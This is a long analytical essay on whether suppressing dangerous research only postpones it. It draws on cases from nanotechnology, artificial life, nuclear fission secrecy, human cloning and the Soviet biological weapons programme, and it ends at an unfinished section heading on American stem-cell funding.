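# Does suppressing risky research only postpone it to a less ethical time?

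## The argument and where it came from

Defenders of the delay argument claim that suppressing research many people consider dangerous or wrong only postpones it until somebody does it less ethically or less safely. Writers on technology have used the argument to defend work on nanotechnology, engineered organisms and artificial intelligence. It also comes up when people propose to stop a field early, as with mirror bacteria (hypothetical bacteria made of mirror images of the molecules in natural life) or the most capable AI systems.

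Pieces of the argument lie scattered across several authors' writings. Put together, they make four premises:

1. Somebody will develop the technology eventually, whatever any one group decides.
2. A restriction removes mainly the careful researchers, because they are the ones who obey it.
3. Conditions at the later time will be worse than conditions now.
4. Stopping forfeits the safety knowledge and the warning time that the research would have produced.

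The conclusion is that researchers should do the work now and do it openly.

Premise 1 supports very little by itself. A patient who will eventually die still has good reason to delay death, and delaying a dangerous technology by thirty years is worthwhile if people live well in those years or use them to prepare. To get from "it will happen anyway" to "do it now", a defender of the argument has to show that waiting makes things worse, which the other three premises are meant to show. Premise 2 concerns the people who do the research, and premise 3 concerns the world they do it in. One can hold without the other, since a restriction might drive out careful researchers while laws and defences were improving. The word "openly" in the conclusion also needs separate support, because publication spreads dangerous methods along with safety knowledge.

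### Forms of suppression

Suppression here means any deliberate restriction that stops or slows a line of research. A legal ban binds everyone in a jurisdiction until lawmakers repeal it. A funding cut leaves the work lawful and affects only the people who depended on that funder. A moratorium is a temporary halt, usually with a date or a condition for resuming, so its supporters already accept that it only postpones the work. Secrecy lets the work continue but keeps the results from outsiders. Voluntary restraint binds only those who choose it. Relinquishment means giving up a whole field, or one line of research within it, by treaty, law or common consent because people judge its products too dangerous.

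Premise 2 fits some of these forms of suppression much better than others. Voluntary restraint removes conscientious researchers almost by definition, since those who don't care carry on. A funding cut stops careful and careless researchers alike if both relied on the same grants. Secrecy may remove no researchers, though it prevents the outside scrutiny that premise 4 relies on.

### Artificial life and Farmer and Belin's forecast

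The argument took shape partly in artificial life, the study and making of systems with the properties of living things, in software, machines or chemistry. J. Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Alletta Belin, who worked at a law firm, gave an early survey of the field in *Artificial Life* (1990). They listed properties that people associate with life, including self-reproduction, a stored self-description, metabolism and the ability to evolve, and treated being alive as a matter of degree.

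Their software example is the computer virus, which copies itself, carries its own description and runs on its host's electricity, but evolves mostly through the work of human programmers. For machines, they described a NASA study of self-copying modules that would mine aluminium on the Moon. The study group thought that 100 metric tons of material on the lunar surface would be enough to start. For chemistry, they pointed to Sidney Fox's experiments, which produced bacteria-sized spheres from protein-like molecules. These had some lifelike properties, though nobody would call them alive.

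Farmer and Belin expected a new class of organisms within fifty to a hundred years, "whether or not" anyone studied artificial life as a science. They reasoned that better computers and engineered bacteria are useful at each step, so somebody will pay for the next one. They also extrapolated the growth of computing power, which had been about a thousandfold every twenty years, and predicted hardware comparable to a human brain by about 2025. An error of a factor of 1,000 in the estimate would move that date by only twenty years. This is decent evidence that the tools would exist, but much weaker evidence that anyone would use them to build robust artificial organisms. Farmer and Belin conceded that the software was far harder to predict.

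Farmer and Belin argued that artificial life was worth studying even if it was coming anyway, because study could help people understand, guide and control what emerges. They added that human designers would shape the first organisms' form and drives, at least at the outset. This is a version of premise 4. Their account of VENUS, a simulation in which small programs mutate and compete for computer memory, could also be used to support premise 2. Its designers sealed it so that nothing could escape into the operating system, and Farmer and Belin wrote that all responsible researchers in the field follow such a protocol. A defender of the delay argument could easily add that a ban would drive out exactly these researchers, though Farmer and Belin did not say so.

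Near the end, they hoped for treaties to suppress military uses of artificial life before such uses appear. The best way to reconcile this hope with their belief that artificial life was inevitable is that they forecast only that it would arrive "in one form or another". Economic pressure could make some form of artificial life nearly certain while still leaving people able to choose whether to build particular forms, such as self-reproducing weapons. They also argued for acting early because nuclear weapons had shown how hard it is to agree on dismantling a weapon that already exists, and war machines that reproduce might be impossible to dismantle at all.

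### Drexler's earlier case against bans

Four years earlier, in *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler (1986) had made a fuller case about nanotechnology (building devices molecule by molecule) and AI. He considered each way of stopping research in turn. He argued that if individuals refrain, others will carry the work forward. If citizens win a ban in their own country, another country will take the lead, probably a more repressive one, because popular movements can win only where the people hold power.

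Drexler thought a verifiable worldwide ban more promising but still close to impossible, for two reasons. First, biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, as ordinary computing does to AI, so negotiators would find no natural place to draw a line, and each step along the way would bring medical, military and economic benefits. Second, inspection would be harder than it is for reactors and missiles, which are large, because a dangerous replicator is microscopic and software has no physical size. The remaining option was force, but a power that tried to impose a ban this way would have to conquer rivals armed with nuclear weapons, then watch the entire world without a lapse while holding back its own scientists. If it failed, threats would emerge in secret in a world that had prevented open work on "active shields", his name for automated defences that resemble an immune system.

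All four premises are there in some form, but Drexler did not conclude that everything should go ahead at once and in the open. He wanted "selective, intelligently targeted delay" until defences were ready. He also suggested that the leading force might destroy the records of how it built its first assemblers, the molecular machines that would build everything else. He admitted that such tactics would only gain time, but he thought that was worthwhile. His support for delay depended on who was delayed, because he believed that the democracies were ahead and would have more time for caution if they slowed their rivals, but less if they slowed themselves.

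### Joy's call for relinquishment

The best-known proposal to give up whole areas of research came from Bill Joy, a computer engineer who was then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differ from twentieth-century weapons technologies because their products can copy themselves and because small groups could misuse them with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large facilities. He proposed that humanity hold back the most dangerous of these technologies by giving up the search for some kinds of knowledge.

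His model was biological weapons, which the United States unilaterally stopped developing on the reasoning that they take enormous effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993. The American reasoning bears on premise 1. If the first discovery is the main obstacle, a careful, well-funded laboratory that makes it may give others a weapon they might not otherwise have obtained.

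Joy also rejected the defensive half of premise 4. He thought Drexler's shields would be extremely dangerous themselves, since nothing could guarantee that an artificial immune system would not attack the biosphere, and he doubted that anyone could build defences in time. He was less sure of his own remedy, relinquishment, which needs agreement across humanity. Without that agreement, he foresaw an arms race. He wrote that verification gets harder the more the forbidden work looks like legitimate work, and that these technologies don't divide cleanly into commercial and military uses. He called the problem difficult but solvable, citing work already done for the biological weapons treaty, but offered no design for an inspection system that would cover the world's biotechnology and software companies.

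### The replies

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had alarmed Joy, answered him in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. He shared Joy's worry about self-replication but objected to abandoning broad fields of research. He argued that nanotechnology is the end result of a general trend towards miniaturisation and that countless separate projects are pursuing it, so there is no single programme to close. Doing so, he said, would push the fields underground, where "less responsible practitioners" such as terrorists would have all the expertise. This is the bluntest form of premise 2, and Kurzweil gave no example of a field that had gone underground after a ban. "All the expertise" is also a strong claim, because people who work in hiding lose colleagues, suppliers and published results, and may well end up less capable as well as less responsible.

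Kurzweil accepted "fine-grained relinquishment". He endorsed a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, under which nanotechnologists would agree not to build physical devices that can replicate in a natural environment. A second rule would forbid replicators that carry their own instructions, so each device would have to fetch its codes from a secure central server. For the rest he relied on regulators, police surveillance and technical defences, and he cited computer viruses as evidence that such defences can work. People had feared that viruses would destroy the networks they spread through, but protective software developed in response kept the damage to a small fraction of the networks' benefits. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses don't kill anyone, and replied that this makes people more willing to release them and slower to respond, so society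 would take a lethal replicator far more seriously. That may be so, but defenders can learn from repeated infections because networks survive them, and a lethal organism might not give them time to learn.

Michael Dertouzos of MIT, who also opposed relinquishment, raised a different objection. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he and Kurzweil disagreed about whether anyone can forecast technology well enough to base a policy on it. Dertouzos held that nobody had grounds to assert that machine intelligence would or would not arrive. He meant this as a reason not to give up a field out of fear, but it counts equally against premise 1, because someone who cannot forecast a technology cannot call it inevitable. He also thought the ratio of good people to evil ones stays roughly constant through history. If he was right, premise 3 has to rest on something other than a decline in character.

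The philosopher Max More was harsher, in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He put the chance of successful global relinquishment at practically zero, because six billion people would not agree to give up such large medical and military benefits, and the world had already failed to contain nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. He thought partial relinquishment would be worse than none, because it would leave responsible people without defenses. He therefore wanted open societies to speed up so they would understand the dangers first. He too left room for voluntary, fine-grained limits where a safer technical path exists, although he expected less cautious developers to ignore them.

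More's essay also contains an argument about what people should value, which is unrelated to delay. He wrote that holding back research prolongs disease, ageing and death, and that relinquishment might be the wrong choice even if it improved humanity's odds of survival. Someone could accept this argument and reject all four premises, or the other way round.

Five years later the two original opponents were on the same side. In *A recipe for destruction*, published in the New York Times, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) objected to the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome after scientists reconstructed the virus. According to an excerpt from the Foresight Institute, they called for international agreements to limit such publications and for a "new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against biological threats. So Kurzweil, who had warned against driving research underground, was now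 asking for some secrecy. This is consistent with his earlier warning if premise 4 covers defensive knowledge but not instructions for making a pathogen, though many experiments yield both. In Popular Science's *We Can Edit Genomes, Create Synthetic Life, and Remake the World*, the bioethicist Alta Charo reported the standard defence of such work, which is that unless scientists do it, they won't know how to detect or counter the threat.

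### What "less ethical" can mean

These authors had different things in mind when they warned about a worse future. "Less ethical" can refer to:

- **Weaker norms among researchers.** The people doing the work care less about harm, or face less criticism from colleagues. Kurzweil's underground practitioners are the example.
- **Weaker laws.** Regulators have less authority over the work, or no knowledge of it.
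- **Worse political conditions.** A repressive government leads the field, or rival states are racing. This was Drexler's main fear.
- **Less readiness to defend against harm.** Detection, treatment and protective technology lag further behind the danger. More and Drexler both argued from this.

Law, politics, readiness to defend and norms need not improve together. Suppose somebody in the mid-1960s had postponed a dangerous biological weapons experiment until 2000. On Joy's account, law improved in between, because states adopted the 1972 convention. Politics also improved, with the end of the Cold War. But readiness to defend worsened. Genetic engineering had spread through private companies, where legitimate and forbidden work are hard to tell apart, and Joy doubted that anyone could build shields against it in time. Kurzweil, in Communications of the ACM, expected that college laboratories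 would soon be able to make designer pathogens. Norms are harder to judge, but Joy wanted scientists to adopt something like a Hippocratic oath, which suggests he did not think the existing ones sufficient.

A defender of premise 3 would have to show that the setback to defence outweighed the benefits of both a treaty and the end of a superpower rivalry. Joy looked at the same decades and concluded that the world needed more treaties.

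## Does suppression only delay research?

Premise 1, that somebody will develop the technology eventually, is hard to test because "eventually" has no deadline. The premise is compatible with a ban that fails within a week or after sixty years, but the difference matters a great deal to anybody deciding whether to support a ban.

### The case for inevitability

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gave a careful version of this idea, which he called the technological completion conjecture. He proposed that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, "if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease". If people neglect one route to a capability, they may reach it indirectly, or instruments and general understanding may improve until the neglected route takes very little effort. If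 he is right, funding decisions affect when and in what order people obtain these capabilities, but not which ones they eventually obtain.

Bostrom accepted that the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop with any amount of effort. Or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even while research elsewhere continued, as Joy hoped when he proposed relinquishment. The conjecture also assumes that scientific research continues, so it would not apply if a catastrophe ended research.

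Bostrom's conjecture is plausible, but it doesn't fully support the delay argument. It has no time limit, so no finite period of history could refute it. It also concerns capabilities, whereas bans usually target particular methods, so people who obey a ban on a dangerous method might gain the same capability through a safer one. Bostrom added that obtaining a capability doesn't mean that anybody will use it.

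Independent simultaneous discovery is better evidence that a restriction makes little difference in the short run. If several groups are about to find the same thing, stopping one of them changes almost nothing. The philosopher Toby Ord gives an example in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, in which each neutron that hits a nucleus would release more neutrons to hit others. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea in 1934. In January 1939, news spread that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them (fission). Within about a week, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction.

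The same history also has counterexamples. Fermi's team began splitting uranium in 1934 without realising it, and physicists and chemists missed the explanation for four years, although Ida Noddack had suggested it. Later, scientists in the American bomb programme failed for two years to see that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons, until British scientists explained it. Those in the German programme apparently never considered fast neutrons. Discoveries come in clusters once the last necessary finding is public. Before that, very good scientists can miss an insight for years, and stopping the right group might delay it further.

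Falling tool costs fit Bostrom's second mechanism. Separating the rare explosive form of uranium from the common form took about 60 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget. The Americans tried centrifuges for this and gave up. According to Ord, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States got centrifuges working after the war with fairly minor changes and existing engineering techniques. The centrifuges were about fifty times more efficient than the alternatives.

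However, Rick Korzekwa (2023) points out in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* that a technology usually gets cheaper as people produce more of it, so restricting its use can keep it expensive. Nuclear power plants in France and the United States followed this pattern until about 1970, then became more expensive, steeply in the United States and more gradually in France. Korzekwa blames regulation and public opposition, which reduced both the number of plants and the small experiments from which engineers could learn. The argument that tools will get cheaper anyway is therefore strongest when other industries pay for them. A ban on one use of DNA synthesis would have little effect on its price, unlike a ban on nearly all uses of reactors.

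### Technologies that people have held back

Katja Grace (2022) disputed the assumption that valuable technologies are unstoppable in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She listed technologies that concern about safety or ethics had greatly slowed, even though she guessed they would have substantial economic value. One was vaccination against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s. Her list also included nuclear energy, gene drives and the genetic modification of humans.

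She thought economic pressure was weaker than people assume, even where nobody objects to a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria. There was no ban on penicillin, and bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year in 1930, but nobody seriously tried to develop it into a drug until 1939.

Grace works with AI Impacts, a research group that has tried to collect such cases more systematically. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall on others. This definition excludes technologies that simply didn't work. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* separates three cases that its researchers investigated from a longer list that they did not:

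- **Geoengineering.** Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could reduce global warming. AI Impacts puts the value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and Korzekwa puts the cost at only $1 billion to $10 billion. Scientists and environmental groups have blocked even the experiments that would have to come first.
- **Nuclear power.** Several countries have prevented or restricted it, at an estimated cost of $1 billion to $10 billion and thousands of lives a year.
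- **Vaccine challenge trials.** Researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. Nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

These sums are large, but it isn't clear that anyone could have earned them. A vaccine company that saved lives by finishing two months earlier might have earned little extra, and no company can charge the whole world for a cooler climate. Korzekwa considers this the main reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. The doubt is serious because premise 1 relies on the self-interest of whoever comes next.

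Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, drew on a wider range of history in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Some of his cases are unintended delays. English inventors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Other cases are deliberate decisions to stop. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological "death dust" weapons, and Edward Teller's proposed bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more analysis.

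Many of these examples are weaker evidence against premise 1 than they look, because the premise requires only that *somebody* go ahead. Most states that considered nuclear weapons gave them up, but others built them. Italy banned nuclear power, while France built a great deal of it. Such cases are good evidence that restraint can slow the spread of a technology, which may be reason enough to want it. Only cases where the whole world held back count directly against premise 1, and there are far fewer of those.

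### The fission secret, 1939–40

Szilard's attempt to keep fission research secret is a good test because many participants later described what they did and why. Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (Physics Today, 1976) reconstructs the attempt from their papers and from interviews.

Szilard patented his idea for a nuclear chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists disliked secrecy in science. They also thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the particular reactions he was considering.

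Fission made the danger more concrete. A chain reaction in uranium would be possible only if each split nucleus released enough new neutrons, so the number of neutrons became the result to keep secret. When Szilard asked Fermi in January 1939 to keep fission work quiet, Fermi answered, "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris that some physicists might agree to withhold results, and that he would send a cable if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission work and didn't mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French team assumed the plan had been abandoned and published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

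Fermi and Szilard's groups at Columbia University had found the neutrons independently and estimated about two per fission. They finished writing up the work on 15 March, the day German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia, and sent it to the Physical Review the next day. Szilard and Teller then pressed Fermi to hold it back. Fermi disliked the idea but said he would accept the majority's decision and asked the journal to delay publication. When he heard about the French paper, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that the exact number of neutrons was still unpublished.

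For a few weeks the plan gathered support. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, cabled the French team to propose that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what, but that the journals not print them until the authors were sure publication would do no harm. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft agreed to help and expected the main British journals to cooperate. A group in Washington promised to withhold future results. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan could work but drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to follow it. The editor of the Physical Review, who handled nearly every important American physics paper, also joined.

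The French refused. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, the French might lose both the credit and the funding they needed to develop nuclear energy. They also expected copies to leak. Like Fermi and Bohr, they thought an atomic bomb was many years away at best, so secrecy had definite drawbacks and might not help. Weart suggests they might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

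Ord dates the French paper with the neutron count to 22 April. One week later, German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a secret project in the war office followed immediately. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, concludes that the self-censorship effort largely collapsed when Joliot-Curie refused to cooperate. In 1939 the effort delayed the Columbia papers by at most a few weeks and did not delay the French papers, which were enough to prompt the German work.

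Weart found that physicists' self-censorship had become fairly complete by some time after the spring of 1940. Several major results from this period went unpublished, including the findings that graphite can slow neutrons enough to run a reactor and that a reactor could make plutonium. In Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls's finding that enough explosive uranium could feasibly be separated for a bomb also stayed out of print. Even Joliot-Curie's team left its work on a self-sustaining reactor unpublished, and by then France was at war.

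The graphite result is the most likely case of secrecy significantly delaying a rival. German physicists later concluded from a faulty measurement that graphite would not work, and they relied on heavy water, which was scarce. An American paper might have corrected them, but nobody can say how much time they lost. Germany might well have failed even with the right information about graphite. Its project had a far smaller budget than the American one, and by Ord's account even the American effort drifted under a badly run committee until it won serious political support. Secrecy also alerted Soviet physicists to the American programme, which they worked out in 1940 when well-known names disappeared from the journals.

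### Human reproductive cloning

Cloning a person to produce a child is a much better candidate for worldwide restraint. In 1996 scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep from an adult udder cell, which they fused with an egg stripped of its genetic material. It took 277 fused eggs to get one lamb. After they announced the birth in 1997, many countries banned using the method to make a human baby. The United Nations adopted a declaration against human cloning in 2005, but it isn't binding, and the United States never passed a federal ban. In *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, the blogger natezsharpe attributes the restraint to near-universal revulsion, which created a strong norm without a perfect global treaty.

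The technical obstacles have shrunk since then. In 2013 a team led by Shoukhrat Mitalipov in Oregon used the technique to make human embryos that developed far enough to yield stem cells. In 2018 researchers in Shanghai reported cloning two healthy macaques from foetal cells by the same basic method, after placing embryos in 21 surrogates. When they used cells from adult monkeys, the infants died soon after birth. Nobody has shown that a cloned human embryo can develop into a healthy child, but there is no obvious reason it never could. An attempt now would probably mean many failed pregnancies and a high risk of a sick or dying baby.

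Nobody has ever verified the birth of a cloned human. Clonaid, a company linked to the Raelian religious movement, claimed one in December 2002 but never let independent scientists test the child's DNA.

One of the most famous prohibited experiments in biology has apparently not been done for almost thirty years, even though the tools have improved and fertility clinics have spread across the world. This counts against the view that a ban merely moves the work to another laboratory. Grace finds it notable that countries barely pursue human cloning or human genetic modification, even without an explicit agreement among them, because she thinks these technologies would make a country more competitive.

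Her point about competitiveness seems wrong for cloning. A government that cloned its best scientist would have to wait twenty-five years to learn whether the clone was interested in science. natezsharpe makes a similar point about long feedback cycles. Infertile couples usually have other options, such as donated eggs or sperm. Because demand for cloning is so weak, thirty years of restraint is less impressive than it would be for a profitable technology.

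The norm against human cloning could still be broken, because one determined scientist was enough to break the similar norm against gene editing. He edited the genes of human embryos in China, and babies were born from them. China imprisoned him, which may have discouraged imitators. A clone would also be easier to hide than a nuclear test, since a cloned child looks like any other child and the parents might have good reasons to say nothing. Failed pregnancies would be harder to conceal, because each attempt would involve egg donors, surrogates and doctors. It's likely that no cloned child exists, but the absence of a verified case doesn't prove it.

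### What separates the outcomes

The cases fall roughly into four groups, although "abandoned" can only mean "abandoned so far".

| Outcome | Examples | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned | Radiological "death dust"; Teller's giant bomb | Little demand from states that had other weapons; few states able to build them |
| Postponed for decades | Reproductive cloning; much geoengineering research; strep A vaccine trials | Strong norms or regulators; rewards small, distant or hard to capture |
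| Postponed briefly | Some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s; covid vaccine challenge trials | High demand; the restriction was temporary, or regulators and ethics boards eventually gave permission |
| Unaffected | The neutron count of 1939 | Modest laboratory work; a rival team ready to publish |

Demand from someone who can collect the reward seems to matter most. Cost matters less than one might expect. Geoengineering is cheap compared with its possible benefits, and cloning costs far less than an enrichment plant, but neither has gone ahead at scale. A low cost does mean that more people could break a restriction, which matters once one of them badly wants to.

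A rule is easier to enforce when violations are visible. Korzekwa notes that if someone starts to build a nuclear power plant in the United States, others will find out fairly early. The 1939 neutron experiments were harder to notice because they took place in ordinary physics laboratories. Reputation can partly make up for low visibility, because a scientist who wants credit for a forbidden result has to reveal it.

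The number of groups capable of a discovery is a poor guide, on its own, to whether suppression will work. The French team thought it had competitors everywhere, but Weart found that only one other group, at Columbia, was doing a similar experiment. Even with two groups, suppression failed, because a measurement becomes public as soon as one group publishes it. By contrast, a country that wants nuclear power must build many plants and get permission for each, which gives opponents many chances to stop it. Agreements to withhold information therefore need almost complete participation, while restrictions on building and using things can do some good with much less.

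Maas, in Verfassungsblog, adds features that have made it easier for a single country to stop, including a long development path with an uncertain payoff and no profitable products along the way, control by one institution, and public aversion. A government can end such a project by cutting one budget. But Drexler expected every step in nanotechnology to bring some benefit, and Farmer and Belin later expected the same of artificial life. If they were right, most of the abandoned weapons are poor precedents for those fields.

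### Why the historical sample misleads

A success rate calculated from these lists would mean very little. People remember dangerous weapons that were built and treaties that failed, but technologies that nobody built get little mention, if any. Maas argues that this makes restraint look rarer than it was. Historians may also misread the cases they do find, by assuming that a state gave up a promising technology because it never worked and would otherwise have raced to build it.

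There are also biases in the other direction, since researchers who look for restraint will find some that isn't there. Maas's essay includes the decline of electric cars in the early twentieth century, which it attributes partly to the image of petrol cars as more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time are at least as good an explanation. His list also includes nuclear-powered aircraft, where cost was a problem as well as risk. AI Impacts lists airships among the cases it considers plausible but hasn't investigated.

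Secret work makes restraint look more successful than it is. The Soviet Union kept researching biological weapons after the convention that banned them, and anyone listing successes before outsiders learned of the programme would have counted it as having stopped. Many of the celebrated agreements also date from roughly 1963 to 1975, natezsharpe observes, when politics may have been unusually favourable to them.

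Even a well-documented case leaves open the hardest question: what would have happened without the restriction? If a government had banned research on Fleming's penicillin mould in 1928 and lifted the ban in 1939, historians would probably attribute an eleven-year delay to the ban, although the same delay occurred without one. Engineers also abandoned the wartime centrifuge without any suppression, because they had committed to a poor design.

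Comparisons provide a little evidence about whether suppression only delays research. The proposal for solar geoengineering dates back to 1974, but climate scientists treated it as taboo until Paul Crutzen, who edited a major climate journal, published a paper on it in 2006. Korzekwa reports that the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold after two years. Because the basic idea was already decades old, such a sudden jump suggests that the taboo had been holding work back. But worry about climate change was also growing, so some of those papers would probably have appeared anyway. Comparing French and American reactors is similarly useful but has the same weakness, because the two countries differed in more than their regulations.

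### A long delay can change the outcome

Even if every technology on these lists eventually arrives, the length of the delay still matters. Grace suspects that people treat a halt that can't last forever as if it would last essentially no time.

Penicillin shows how much a delay can matter even when the drug eventually arrives. If the 1930 death rate held, bacterial illness killed more than three million Americans in the eleven years before anyone seriously tried to make a drug from Fleming's mould. Penicillin would have saved only some of them, and developing it would have taken time in any case. The ban on strep A vaccine trials may have led to many more deaths, depending on whether a vaccine would have worked.

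These examples count against suppressing useful medicine, but the same reasoning favours delaying a dangerous technology. How much a delay helps depends on what else happens in the meantime. Delaying human cloning has probably already spared some children from harm. If clinics had gone ahead in 1998, they would have used a method that had produced one live lamb from 277 eggs. Animal research continued under the bans, so a child cloned in 2050 might face a much smaller risk.

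A delay can also last until the reason for the research is gone. A challenge trial meant to speed up the first covid vaccine loses most of its purpose once regulators have approved several. Military projects can lose their purpose in the same way. For Szilard, delaying a German bomb until after the war in Europe would have been almost as good as preventing it.

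## Who continues when some researchers stop?

A restriction can delay research for decades and still do harm if the people who continue take bigger risks than those who stopped. Under Premise 2 they will, because restrictions stop careful researchers but not careless ones. The size of the harm depends on displacement, meaning how much of the restricted research other people, funders or countries take up. If they take up very little, their carelessness hardly matters.

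### Where the work can go

Researchers may stay where they are and hide their work, which gives them reason to hide accidents too. In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019), a paper on ways to control dangerous research in that field, the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff lists a drift into secrecy as a possible side effect of making scientists register or report their work.

Researchers may also find private money if a restriction covers only public grants. The American funding pause of 2014 was limited in this way, and it applied to some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. Private funders may require less oversight and publish less, although a rich university spending a donor's money may be as careful as it was before.

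The work may also move abroad when scientists emigrate, team up with foreign colleagues or leave the field to a competing foreign laboratory. The rules there may be looser or stricter. Britain, for example, has required a licence for research on human embryos since 1990, whoever pays for it, while American federal law mostly doesn't restrict privately funded embryo research.

A weak rule can make research more dangerous even if none of it moves elsewhere. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted a worldwide pause in AI development, but he feared that campaigning for one might produce rules with so many loopholes that compliance was in effect voluntary. The people most worried about the risks might then leave AI development while less worried people raced ahead. He still thought an American law against larger training runs would probably be good even before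 other countries joined, because they would see how seriously the United States took the danger, though he had very little confidence in that judgement. He also disclosed a financial interest in two AI companies through his wife.

### A simple test

A small calculation shows how much premise 2 has to establish. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a restriction stops one unit of research at home, and set the risk from that unit at 1. Let L be the work gained elsewhere per unit stopped at home, and let r be the risk per unit elsewhere relative to home. Total risk then changes by

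L × r − 1

so the restriction lowers total risk only if L × r is below 1.

If other people take up 30 percent of the work (L = 0.3) and run twice the risk (r = 2), L × r is 0.6, and total risk falls. If they take up 60 percent at three times the risk, L × r is 1.8, and total risk rises. In both examples there is less research overall and the people who take it up are less careful, so knowing that they are less careful isn't enough to tell whether total risk rises or falls. At an L of 0.3, they would have to be more than about 3.3 times as dangerous for the restriction to increase total risk.

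Karnofsky's worry concerns work that stays at home, so the calculation needs an extra term. Suppose four units of research continue there, and each becomes 10 percent riskier because the most cautious researchers have left. That adds 0.4 to total risk, which cancels the entire benefit in the first example.

The test assumes that risk grows in proportion to the amount of work. That assumption fits laboratory accidents better than discoveries. If one published result gives everybody a dangerous method, as the neutron count could have in 1939, the risk is about the same whether other laboratories take up 30 or 60 percent of the work.

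L counts only work that the restriction caused. A foreign programme that would have gone ahead anyway adds nothing to L, however large or reckless it is. This makes L hard to measure. The best clues are the order of events, whether the restricted researchers or their funding moved elsewhere, and how a similar but unrestricted field developed over the same years.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

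Soviet history appears to fit premise 2. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The Soviet Union then built up a huge secret programme under Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* describes some forty research and production facilities. According to Chas (2022), outsiders learned the full extent of the violation only in the 1990s, after defectors described it.

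But the decision to expand came before the Convention. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates it to some time between 1969 and 1971, and traces Soviet work on these weapons to the 1920s. He and a co-author interviewed former Biopreparat scientists, and he gives much of the credit for the expansion to two men, one of them Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and Ovchinnikov seems to have concluded that only a military programme would bring in the money to catch up in genetic engineering. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support."

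The other was Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the existing programme. Some of his colleagues thought biological weapons were pointless now that the country had so many nuclear ones, and he could point to genetic engineering in response.

American restraint played a different part from the one premise 2 would suggest, because Soviet officials apparently didn't believe in it. A Soviet delegation visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told scientists in the Soviet programme that they had to develop biological weapons because the Americans were still doing so. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably argued that the United States had merely moved the work to companies and universities. If so, the false belief that American research had moved rather than stopped helped to justify the Soviet programme.

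On this account, neither Nixon's decision nor the Convention moved much work to the Soviet Union, and L was close to zero. The account is partly guesswork, because the Soviet documents remain secret and the scientists Zilinskas interviewed were not senior enough to know how their leaders had decided. Some Soviet planners may well have seen an advantage in their country being the only major power with such weapons.

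The Convention probably did make the Soviet programme more secretive. Zilinskas writes that it was classified even more highly than the nuclear programme because it was about to become illegal. Secrecy can lead to deaths. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than sixty people, the authorities blamed tainted meat. But the work was secret and dangerous long before any treaty banned the development of these weapons. In the 1930s the deputy director of a Soviet institute caught plague without realising it while developing a vaccine, then travelled to Moscow and infected two other people, and all three died.

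### American stem-cell funding after 2001

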